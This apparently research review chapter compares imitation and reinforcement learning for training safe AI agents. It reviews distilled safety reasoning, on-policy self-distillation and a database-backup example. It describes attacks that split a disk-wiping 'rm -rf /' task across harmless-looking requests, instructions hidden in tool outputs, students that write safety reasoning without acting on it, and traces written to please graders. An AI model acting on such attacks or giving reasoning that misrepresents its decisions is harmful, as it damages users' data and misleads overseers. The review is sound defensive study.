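In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) varied the traces' author more widely, using seven demonstrators and six students. Each demonstrator saw a request together with the relevant safety policies and wrote a trace and a response. The developers then removed the policies and trained the student on the request, trace and response. OpenAI researchers introduced this procedure as *deliberative alignment*.

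Larger demonstrators wrote fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer. The safety of a demonstrator's own answers would therefore be a poor basis for choosing one. The students' usefulness was more closely related to demonstrator size. Traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter demonstrator cut a 14-billion-parameter student's scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 48% to 57%.

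Here the policies are privileged information, yet the students became safer without them. A policy is the same for every request of a given type, so the student can learn it from many examples. It could learn in the same way that a backup on the same disk is lost if the disk fails.

The copied reasoning did not fully control the students' behaviour. For many requests that drew an unsafe answer, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. Unsafe answers often contained safety reasoning, but the students' activations on them were closer to those of the original model, before training. Choosing the sample whose activations were least like the original model's reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. This suggests that the students had learned to write safety reasoning more reliably than to act on it.

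### Scoring the student's own safety attempts

ThinkSafe trains on text that the initial student wrote under an instruction. In *OPSA*, the current student writes without an instruction, and a frozen copy given a safety context scores every token. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on five models in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their composite score was 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two rates of refusing harmless requests.

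| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Gain over ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.76 | 69.23 | 78.08 | 8.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.78 | 82.69 | 88.18 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.28 | 96.08 | 96.38 | 0.30 |

Across all five models, the average gain was 4.0 points, and reasoning scores rose by an average of 3.0 points. Much of the safety gain on the small models came from fewer needless refusals. On Qwen3-0.6B, about 60% of the 5.49-point gain came from one benchmark of harmless requests, where refusals fell from 24.4% to 7.6%. OPSA gives its scoring copy a context that encourages helpful answers to harmless requests, which ThinkSafe lacks. The two methods therefore differ in states, loss and information at once.

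Fu and colleagues found that the choice of context matters a great deal. They wrote 30 candidate contexts and measured how often each one turned the frozen copy's unsafe answer into a safe one, which they call the *teacher flip rate*. They then trained each of three models with three contexts whose flip rates lay between 9% and 78%, and a higher rate always gave a less harmful student. For a single model, this order would occur by chance one time in six, but it is less likely to occur by chance in all three.

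Lee and colleagues had also tried on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, using their simple refusal instruction as the context. The average failure rate over four benchmarks was 28.9%, compared with 29.65% for ThinkSafe, and training took 37.2 hours instead of about 3, including data generation. On-policy self-distillation therefore beat ThinkSafe by less than one point in this test but by more than five in Fu and colleagues' test, although both tests used the same model and the student's own states. Differences in the benchmarks, the loss and the fine-tuning may explain part of this gap. Fu and colleagues' searched contexts are another plausible cause. If so, the benefit depends more on the context given to the scoring copy than on whose text the student learns from.

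### The loss of on-policy self-distillation

OPSA adapts a more general method, *on-policy self-distillation*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in January 2026. The teacher is the student's own initial model with some extra information in its context, and it scores text the student has just written. Because the student always trains on its own text, the extra information is the main thing left to vary. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method for mathematical reasoning and describe one training step as follows.

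1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes a response $y_1, \dots, y_m$.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the privileged information $c$ (usually a worked solution) and the student's response. It writes nothing. At every position, it computes its probabilities for the next token.
3. The program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position $i$:

$$D_i = \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<i}) \,\log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<i})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

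4. The program caps the contribution of each vocabulary item $v$, so that no single word dominates, and averages $D_i$ over the response and over a batch of problems.
5. It updates only the student. Apart from the effect of the cap, the student's score for a token moves in proportion to $p_T(v) - p_S(v)$, so tokens that the teacher considers more likely gain probability.

If the teacher runs in the same mode as the student and $c$ is empty, the two start out identical and the loss is zero, so any learning has to come from the added text.

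If $c$ is the backup inventory, the student still learns to guess whether a table has a backup, as it did when a demonstrator who could see the inventory relabelled the student's runs.

### Why an informed teacher discourages checking

The teacher's effect on a token has a simple interpretation. At the start of training, teacher and student share one model $p$. If that model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

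$$\log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \log \frac{p(c \mid x, y_{\le i})}{p(c \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The left side is how much the teacher favours the token, and the right side is how much the token makes the privileged text easier to predict. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information, and Robert and Qader credit Shen and colleagues with identifying it as the training signal. Tokens that state part of the solution score well, while words such as "wait" and "maybe" score badly because someone who has read the solution has little reason to hesitate.

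In the database example, suppose the student initially runs the backup check on 20% of tables, while the copy with the inventory runs it on 2%. The score for starting a check is $\log(0.02/0.20)$, or −2.3, on every table, whether or not a backup exists. Claims about backups score positively on some tables and negatively on others. As with behaviour cloning, the student gradually learns not to check but still guesses whether a backup exists.

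Robert and Qader report evidence of such an effect from Kaur and colleagues, who gave solutions to the teachers of *thinking models*, which reason at length before they answer. The students' accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts, fell by up to 17% relative to the starting model. They verified and corrected themselves less, and their reasoning had fewer points at which it could change direction. Giving teachers the solutions helped instruction-tuned models, which have less of this behaviour to lose.

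The damage also depended on how much the student was allowed to write. A full demonstration gave the best results when the output limit was low, but this advantage reversed as the limit rose. A developer who tests such a student only on short outputs could miss the damage.

A model's average success can rise while its range of solutions narrows. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher saw a correct solution drawn from the student's own successes, so common approaches appeared in its context more often and rare ones died out.

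These findings come from mathematics, where the lost checks are lines of reasoning. An agent checks its work by running commands that bring in new information, so losing those checks could do more harm.

### Replacing the solution with a control

If self-distillation works by passing on the solution, a solution to a different problem should be useless. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with long reasoning (thinking mode) or without it. The students always answered without it. The table shows average benchmark scores for the 8-billion-parameter student after training on mathematics or science problems.

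| Teacher's mode | What the teacher sees besides the problem | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Non-thinking | The correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Non-thinking | Another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking | The correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking | Nothing | 60.3 | 60.8 |

With a non-thinking teacher, the wrong solution scored 8.1 points higher than the right one on mathematics, but with a thinking teacher the solution made almost no difference on average. The two modes used different training lengths and test settings, so only rows with the same mode are comparable. Each row is one training run. When Shrestha and Tessier resampled the problems in individual benchmarks, the wrong solution's advantage held up on two of the competition sets.

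The results were more mixed for smaller students. When the teacher was in thinking mode and the problems were mathematical, the correct solution helped students with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters on several competition benchmarks. On science problems, it did not help the 4-billion-parameter student, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student did better without it on all three benchmarks. The solution's usefulness therefore depended on the model and the subject, even though every student trained on its own text.

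To see what the solution contributed, they split the difference between teacher and student into two parts. Let $T$ be the teacher's probabilities with the solution, $N$ the teacher's without it, and $S$ the student's:

$$\log T - \log S = (\log T - \log N) + (\log N - \log S)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the solution, and the second is what the teacher would have taught without it, such as habits from thinking mode. At the start of training with a thinking teacher, the solution's effect made up 46% of the total on mathematics and 39% on science, measured as a projection. The solution considerably changed what the teacher taught but did not reliably improve the 8-billion-parameter student.

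The student's predictions moved more toward the model's own thinking mode than toward the solution. This fits the idea that training revived abilities the model already had, but doesn't establish it, because Shrestha and Tessier found much of the same alignment when they computed the two directions from unrelated problems.

They also compared the effect of adding a solution with the effect of switching on thinking mode. For all five kinds of reference they tried, the correct text moved the teacher's predictions towards thinking mode less than text from another problem did. This fits the idea that a teacher deliberates less when it has the answer, though it does not show why the scores differed.

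Shrestha and Tessier cite two papers from August 2026 with related results. Ichihara and colleagues likewise found that showing the teacher the solution to a different problem can preserve or improve performance. Nguyen and colleagues showed that a token which becomes more likely when the teacher sees the solution isn't necessarily useful to learn. A gain from self-distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned what the teacher knew.

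These results suggest that training on on-policy states is not enough to fix the problem by itself. Every student learned from its own text, but the outcome still depended on what information the teacher had. The results are also evidence against the claim that privileged information always does harm, since adding it sometimes helped and often changed nothing.

### Which information does harm

Robert and Qader adopt a criterion from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it observes when it acts. In *Learning by Cheating*, a driving program that had access to the exact layout of the street trained another program that had only a camera. The camera image showed that layout, so the second program could use the image to choose the same action.

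The safety experiments mostly meet this condition. Even when only the teacher is told "This request is harmful", the student can usually tell that from the request. That may be why giving the teacher the verdict can improve safety, while giving it a worked solution can make a mathematics student reason less. The backup inventory does not meet the condition until the student runs the check.

Robert and Qader rank kinds of information by how directly they reveal the solution. They rate the final answer as the riskiest, followed by a worked solution, with plans, lists of criteria and feedback on errors less risky. They call the ranking only partly supported, and some results fit it poorly. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, for example, a bare final answer kept the student closer to its original behaviour than a full demonstration did.

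Two comparisons support the middle of the ranking. Yu and colleagues gave different kinds of help to a stronger teacher and tested the students on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Students scored 63.0 when the teacher had no help, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints for each step without the calculations. Kara and Ersoy used self-distillation and gave the teacher a critique that repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Giving the teacher this critique beat giving it a reference solution by 5.27 points. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions everywhere, including in correct steps, while the critique changed them where the student had gone wrong.

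Feedback on errors differs from the inventory in a way that a small calculation makes clear. Suppose the student claims a backup on a share $q$ of tables, starting at 50%, and half of all tables have one. The teacher sees a report only after a run that has lost a table, and with that report it would make the claim just 10% of the time. Without a report, it behaves like the student. A loss occurs in $q/2$ of the runs, so if the teacher's weights keep up with the student's, the next share is

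$$q' = \left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right) q + \frac{q}{2} \cdot 0.1$$

The share keeps falling until it reaches 10%. If the teacher stays frozen at the initial model, the share falls only to about 42%, because most runs still pull the student back to its old habit. With the inventory as the privileged information, the share stays at 50% whether or not the teacher is frozen. Loss reports work better because they arrive only after wrong guesses, while the inventory rewards every lucky guess.

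Hübotter and colleagues proposed *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* at about the same time as Zhao's method. It uses feedback such as error messages from running the student's code, and its teacher's weights can be a moving average of the student's. Robert and Qader say it extends the approach to code and agentic tasks. But the experiments above that isolate the effect of privileged information don't include a fact like the backup, which the student can learn only by running a command.

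## Risk analysis before actions: imitation and reinforcement learning compared

A student can find out what a command does by running it, even without a reward to train on. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method they call *early experience*. The student starts from states in the demonstrator's runs, tries actions the demonstrator did not take, and trains on what happens next.

### Reflections written after seeing the result

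One version of the method trains the student on written reflections.

1. At each demonstrated state $s_i$, where the demonstrator took action $a_i$, the student proposes a few alternatives.
2. A program runs the demonstrator's action and each alternative, and records the state that follows each one.
3. The student reads these results and writes a reflection $c_i$ on why the demonstrator's action was the better choice.
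4. The developers take the results out of the context and train the student to write the reflection and then take the demonstrator's action, with the loss $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(c_i, a_i \mid s_i)$. They mix in the plain demonstrations.

For example, in an online shop, the demonstrator clicks on a blue shirt for \$15 and the student tries a red one for \$30. The reflection is that the red shirt exceeds the \$20 budget in the request.

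In another version, *implicit world modeling*, the student first learns to predict the next state from a state and an action, and then imitates the demonstrator as usual. This version uses no reflections.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Both versions beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rate in each environment except SearchQA, which is scored by overlap with the correct answer.

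| Environment | Plain imitation | World modeling | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool calls) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions with search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
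| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The most informative baseline had the student write rationales for the demonstrator's actions without seeing any results. Training on these rationales lowered Llama's success below that of plain imitation, to 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts in the rationales. The student wrote both the rationales and the reflections, so authorship can't explain the difference in success. But seeing the results may not be the only cause. The reflections also compared several actions, and their training data included plain demonstrations, whereas the description of the baseline mentions only examples with rationales.

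The benefit persisted after reinforcement learning. After the same number of GRPO steps, Llama solved 89.8% of WebShop tasks when it started from reflections and 80.5% when it started from plain imitation. On ALFWorld, the figures were 98.5% and 93.8%. Without a supervised stage, GRPO reached 83.6% on ALFWorld but only 0.8% on WebShop. An outcome reward therefore did not make up for what plain imitation had left out, at least within that number of steps.

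### One step away from the demonstrator

All of these benchmarks measure task success, and none measures irreversible damage. The method also takes the student only one step away from the demonstrator's run. Some of the alternative actions were random ones added by a program, not the student's own. In ALFWorld, the program substituted random permitted actions for proposals that the environment did not allow, and in WebShop it mixed in random actions from the start. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of seeing consequences than about training on the states a student reaches by itself.

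In the database example, one step is often too short to show the damage. If the student drops a table that has no backup, the next state shows that the command succeeded. The reporting job that needs the table fails several turns later, so the recorded step doesn't include the failure. A reflection on why the demonstrator took a snapshot first therefore has to rely on general knowledge to explain the danger.

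The recorded results are also privileged information. Suppose the demonstrator has the inventory open and drops a table, while the student tries the backup check as an alternative and finds a backup. Because the reflection must justify the demonstrator's action, it may read, "This table has a backup, so checking would waste a step." The student then learns to write this without having seen the check's result. The shirt example doesn't have this problem because the price and the budget are both in the student's context.

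World modeling is safer in this respect because it teaches the student that a backup check may or may not find a backup, which is true of every table the student will meet. But the imitation stage that follows still trains the student never to run the check.

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, let the student make whole runs. Every few steps, or after a failure, the student names an earlier decision $\tau$ that went wrong and writes a short lesson. A program restores the environment to that point by replaying the earlier commands, and the student decides again with the lesson in its context. The developers then remove the lesson and train the student to take the revised action $a'_\tau$ from the original history $h_\tau$:

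$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a'_\tau \mid h_\tau)\big]$$

A second loss trains the model on decisions from successful runs. The method beat both GRPO and early experience on a range of agent tasks. It raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 13.9 percentage points over the untrained model. On Sokoban, alternating the method with GRPO gave a single-attempt success rate 8 points higher than continuing with GRPO alone.

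For the database student, suppose that half of the tables have backups, that every lost table leads to a revised decision, and that the training data contain one good decision per table. If the student claims a backup on a share $q$ of tables, half of those claims lead to a loss and get revised, so the share in the next round is $q/2$. A starting share of 50% falls to 25% in one round, whereas discarding the failed runs would leave it at 33%. A lesson such as "run the backup check before relying on a backup" can also add checks to the training data even if the student rarely ran them, which neither filtering nor reward can do.

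### Rewarding safe tool use

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to agent safety. Of its 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 involve harmful requests, 235 are ambiguous and 118 are harmless. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote a checklist with items such as whether the agent called a required tool. The checklist covers four areas, which are the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. Programs check every item except refusals, which a model judges. Each area gets a score between −1 and 1, and the reward is a weighted average of the four. The student attempts each task eight times, with at most four turns per attempt, and is trained on the rewards with GRPO.

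For comparison, Loye and colleagues adapted the simple rule-based reward from *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Sha and colleagues. On a harmful request, a run earns the reward only if the student refuses and calls no tool. On an ambiguous request, the student must call at least one tool, and every tool it calls must be on a safe list. On a harmless request, any tool call is enough. For ambiguous requests, the original reward also depends on the presence of tags that mark a tool check, but the adapted version omits this condition.

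The imitation baseline was trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash runs that a safety model had approved. Each table cell gives the average rate of unsafe behaviour on four agent-safety benchmarks, followed by the accuracy of ordinary tool calls, both in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Imitation of Gemini | 39.1 / 57.6 | 38.1 / 57.0 | 36.8 / 65.0 |
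| Rule-based reward | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | Training collapsed |
| RUBAS | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, imitation raised the attack success rate from 5.5% to 21.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 0.4% to 36.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash. After RUBAS, the rate was at most 0.1% for all three models. Loye and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches surface patterns of safety that do not carry over to unfamiliar threats. However, on the largest of the four safety benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash had a lower rate of unsafe behaviour after imitation (32.2%) than after RUBAS (40.4%).

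The comparison changes several things at once. The imitating student copies another model's text, receives no penalty for bad actions, and never trains on its own states. It also uses the same learning rate as GRPO, although Xie and colleagues show how much separate tuning can matter.

Another baseline removes one of these differences. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse run. The pairs were Qwen3-8B's own runs, scored with the RUBAS reward. The trained model still behaved unsafely in 37.6% of cases, and its tool accuracy fell to 60.7%. So training on the student's own text, selected with the same checklist, was not enough to match RUBAS. The advantage of RUBAS may come from generating new runs throughout training, although DPO also used the shared learning rate, which may have hurt its results.

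### Safe targets for the student's own histories

Imitation can also start from the student's own runs. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking requests. One request might ask for a function that returns the delete command `rm -rf`, the next for a function that returns the path `/`, and the last for a program that runs the command on that path, which would erase the disk.

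The ReDiR method records the student's history up to the last request. The same model then receives the whole task as one explicit request, which makes the danger easy to see, and writes reasoning followed by an action that ends the task. If this output passes an audit, it becomes the training target for the original history. Training adjusts only a small add-on, which reads the history and passes eight vectors to the frozen model before each action.

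The target's writer has an advantage over the student, but the student could work out everything in the explicit request from its history. In this respect the request is more like a safety policy than like the backup inventory.

Dai and colleagues trained on 55 file-system tasks and tested on 295 tasks with other tools, including databases and web shops. They also used the AgentDojo benchmark, which includes hidden instructions in tool outputs and measures success on ordinary tasks as well.

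| Base model | Attacks that succeed with other tools, before → after | Attacks that succeed in AgentDojo, before → after | Ordinary tasks solved in AgentDojo, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% | 83.5% → 88.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 11.8% | 56.7% → 54.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% | 27.8% → 26.7% |

ReDiR caused no needless refusals on 50 harmless tasks. The study has no ordinary fine-tuning baseline, but it includes MAGE, a defence in which a separate model, trained with reinforcement learning, inspects each action. With MAGE, 16% to 34% of attacks succeeded on the 295 tasks. About 1% succeeded in AgentDojo, but the agents solved 7 to 14 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks there than without a defence. The two defences differ too much in design to show whether imitation or reward is better. ReDiR does show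 that supervised targets can make an agent much safer with tools it did not train on, which one might have doubted given the imitation baseline in RUBAS.

A smaller test varied only which model wrote the targets for Qwen3.5-9B. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote its own targets, none of 30 attacks succeeded. One succeeded with targets from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, four with targets from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and eleven with targets from Kimi-K2.5. This is some of the best evidence that it matters which model writes a safety trace when the task description stays the same. The effect may be smaller in ordinary fine-tuning, because the test steered a frozen model with eight vectors, which gives it little capacity to learn another model's way of writing.

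### A safe strategy that training did not teach

Refusing is the right answer to a harmful request, but the database student was given a legitimate one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 tasks of this kind from the ToolEmu benchmark. In one, the user's disk is almost full and the agent has to delete files without destroying anything important. Evaluator models score each run separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

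All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. A demonstrator without access to the inventory may therefore also skip the backup check, so a developer who withholds the inventory still has to confirm that the demonstrator performs the check.

Plaut trained four models with DPO on runs by 27 models, choosing the better run in each pair by safety, by helpfulness or by the average of the two. Safety training made the models safer, and on average 84% of this effect remained after later training for helpfulness. But safety and helpfulness traded off along nearly a straight line. None of the trained models learned to be both safe and helpful, although some runs in the training data were both.

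Plaut required the two runs in a pair to differ by at least 2 points, which may explain part of this. These are his typical scores, with the averages added.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Refuses | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Gathering information scores 1.5 points higher than a refusal and 1 to 1.5 points higher than a reckless success, so neither comparison enters the combined training set. The students could learn that gathering information is better than a failed and unsafe attempt, but not that it is better than the two strategies they would otherwise use. Plaut notes that the combined set was small. He did not test reinforcement learning on the student's own runs, so the result provides little evidence about it.

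### Reasoning models without tools

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) comes closer to a matched comparison, using the same prompts for both methods, but it studied models that answer questions, not agents. The imitation data, STAR-1, contain safety reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For reinforcement learning, a reward model scored the student's own trace and answer together. Higher safety scores are better.

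| Model | Training | Safety on AttaQ (0–1) | Safety on AIR-Bench (0–1) | AIME24 mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 |
| | Imitation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on all three measures for both models, but the choice of imitation data made a larger difference. When Qwen3-8B imitated another safety dataset, SafeChain, its AttaQ score fell from 0.73 to 0.49. STAR-1 also helped some students far more than others, raising the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek student but by only 0.02 for Granite-4.0-Tiny, a model with a different design and training history. No student imitated its own safe answers, so the comparison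 again cannot separate the effect of the traces' source from that of the training method.

### Does the written analysis govern the action?

No published study appears to have compared imitation and reinforcement learning for risk analyses. Mouseli and Moayedi found that their agents often followed a swapped trace, but they did not compare models trained by the two methods. A few results are relevant to parts of this comparison.

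Zhang and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B to reason at greater length before acting. Before any training, this raised its success rate slightly, from 0.0% to 1.6% on WebShop and from 25.0% to 28.4% on ALFWorld. After the model had been trained to imitate demonstrations that contained no reasoning, forcing longer reasoning cut its success rate from 47.3% to 0.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 25.8% on ALFWorld. Added text can thus change an imitating student's actions a great deal without improving them. Zhang and colleagues did not report this test for the students trained with GRPO.

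Dai and colleagues varied how much weight the loss gave to the opening of the target's reasoning. Ten of 30 attacks succeeded when the first 16 tokens had the same weight as other reasoning tokens, and none succeeded when they had four times that weight. Without extra weight on the tokens that end the task, 6 of 30 attacks succeeded. These results suggest that the way a trace begins helps determine the action, but that training on the trace alone isn't enough. Dai and colleagues also have a separate category for histories in which the model already makes the right safety decision but does not turn it into a valid command to stop, and there they train only on the command.

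In an example from Plaut, a user asked a safety-trained agent for a larger dose of a medicine without specifying the amount. The agent wrote that it should check the patient's details and ask for the dose, and it issued a valid command to look up the patient. But it put its final answer in the same message, which ended the run before the command could execute. The run received the highest safety score, and asking the user was safe. A database agent that wrote "I will check for a backup" and ended its run the same way would also do no damage, but it would not have checked for one.

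Jia and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on identical text, though not on actions. They gave each trained version passages of reflection written by the original model and measured its uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "but". On unsafe prompts, this uncertainty was 0.24 bits before training, 0.12 after imitation and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the figures were 3.12, 2.73 and 3.00, in the same order. Reinforcement learning left the model about as open to changing course in mathematics as it was before training. A model can be certain of its next word for good or bad reasons, so these figures don't show which version acts on its analysis.

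The opposite could happen with Ge and colleagues' method, which trains the student to act on a lesson that is no longer in its context. The student could take a snapshot without writing why, so a trace with no risk analysis would not show that it had ignored the risk.

### Grading the analysis or only the result

RUBAS subtracts 0.6 from the reward if the reasoning before the final response is empty, because the student might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to a safe score. Any text avoids the penalty, and the trace's content does not affect the reward. The reward model of Jia and colleagues takes both the trace and the answer as input. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought.

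In the database example, a grader of traces could improve on an outcome reward alone, which gives 1 for a lucky guess that a table has a backup and 0.8 for a snapshot. Suppose the grader subtracts 0.5 for any claim about a backup that the student's context does not support. The lucky guess then gets 0.5, less than the 0.8 for a snapshot with the note "backup not verified", so training discourages guessing whether or not the table has a backup. An unsupported claim that "no backup exists" before a snapshot also lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.3.

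This works only if the grader uses the student's own context to judge whether a claim is supported. A grader with access to the inventory would see that the lucky guess is true and leave its reward at 1. If the grader reads the trace without the tool outputs, it could not tell whether the student made a check or only claimed to.

Even when the grader is accurate, grading the trace rewards sentences for satisfying the grader, whether or not the action depends on them, so the student may learn to attach an acceptable risk analysis to a decision it would have made anyway. A developer who wants to use traces as evidence about the agent's decisions has a reason to keep them out of the reward. The reward can still favour verification by counting the backup check itself, which appears in the log as a command with a result.

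### An experiment with information held equal

No published study appears to compare risk analyses that a student copied with those it learned to write from its own outcomes, when both writers had the same information. The material for such an experiment exists. Developers would need a sandbox they can restore after each run, with databases in which some tables have backups, some have none, and some have backups that are stale or stored on the same disk as the data. Every writer would get the same context and tools, including the backup check, but none would see the inventory. Developers would then train copies of one model in four ways.

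| Student | Training |
|---|---|
| Copier | Imitates successful runs by a stronger model, including its risk analyses |
| Rewriter | Imitates the same actions, with risk analyses that the original student wrote from the same context |
| Reward learner | Learns from the outcomes of its own runs |
| Heir | Imitates successful runs by the fully trained reward learner |

The copier and the rewriter differ in who wrote the analysis. The heir and the reward learner differ in how they learned, since the heir copies what the reward learner discovered. Another copier, trained on analyses from a stronger model that has access to the inventory, would show how much harm the missing information does. The developers would have to tune each method separately and report its number of runs and computing time.

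The developers would mainly measure the number of tables lost, the space freed, and the share of claims about backups made after an actual check. To test whether the analysis determines the action, they could repeat Mouseli and Moayedi's trace swap with histories that differ only in the result of the check. If actions follow the trace 40% of the time for one student, roughly the rate in their experiment, and 30% for another, the test would need about 350 pairs per student. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

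If a student trained on the reward learner's traces lost as few tables as the reward learner and ran as many checks, learning from outcomes would be needed to discover good risk analysis, but other models could then learn it by imitation. If the student wrote the same analyses but lost more tables, it would have to learn from the outcomes of its own actions.
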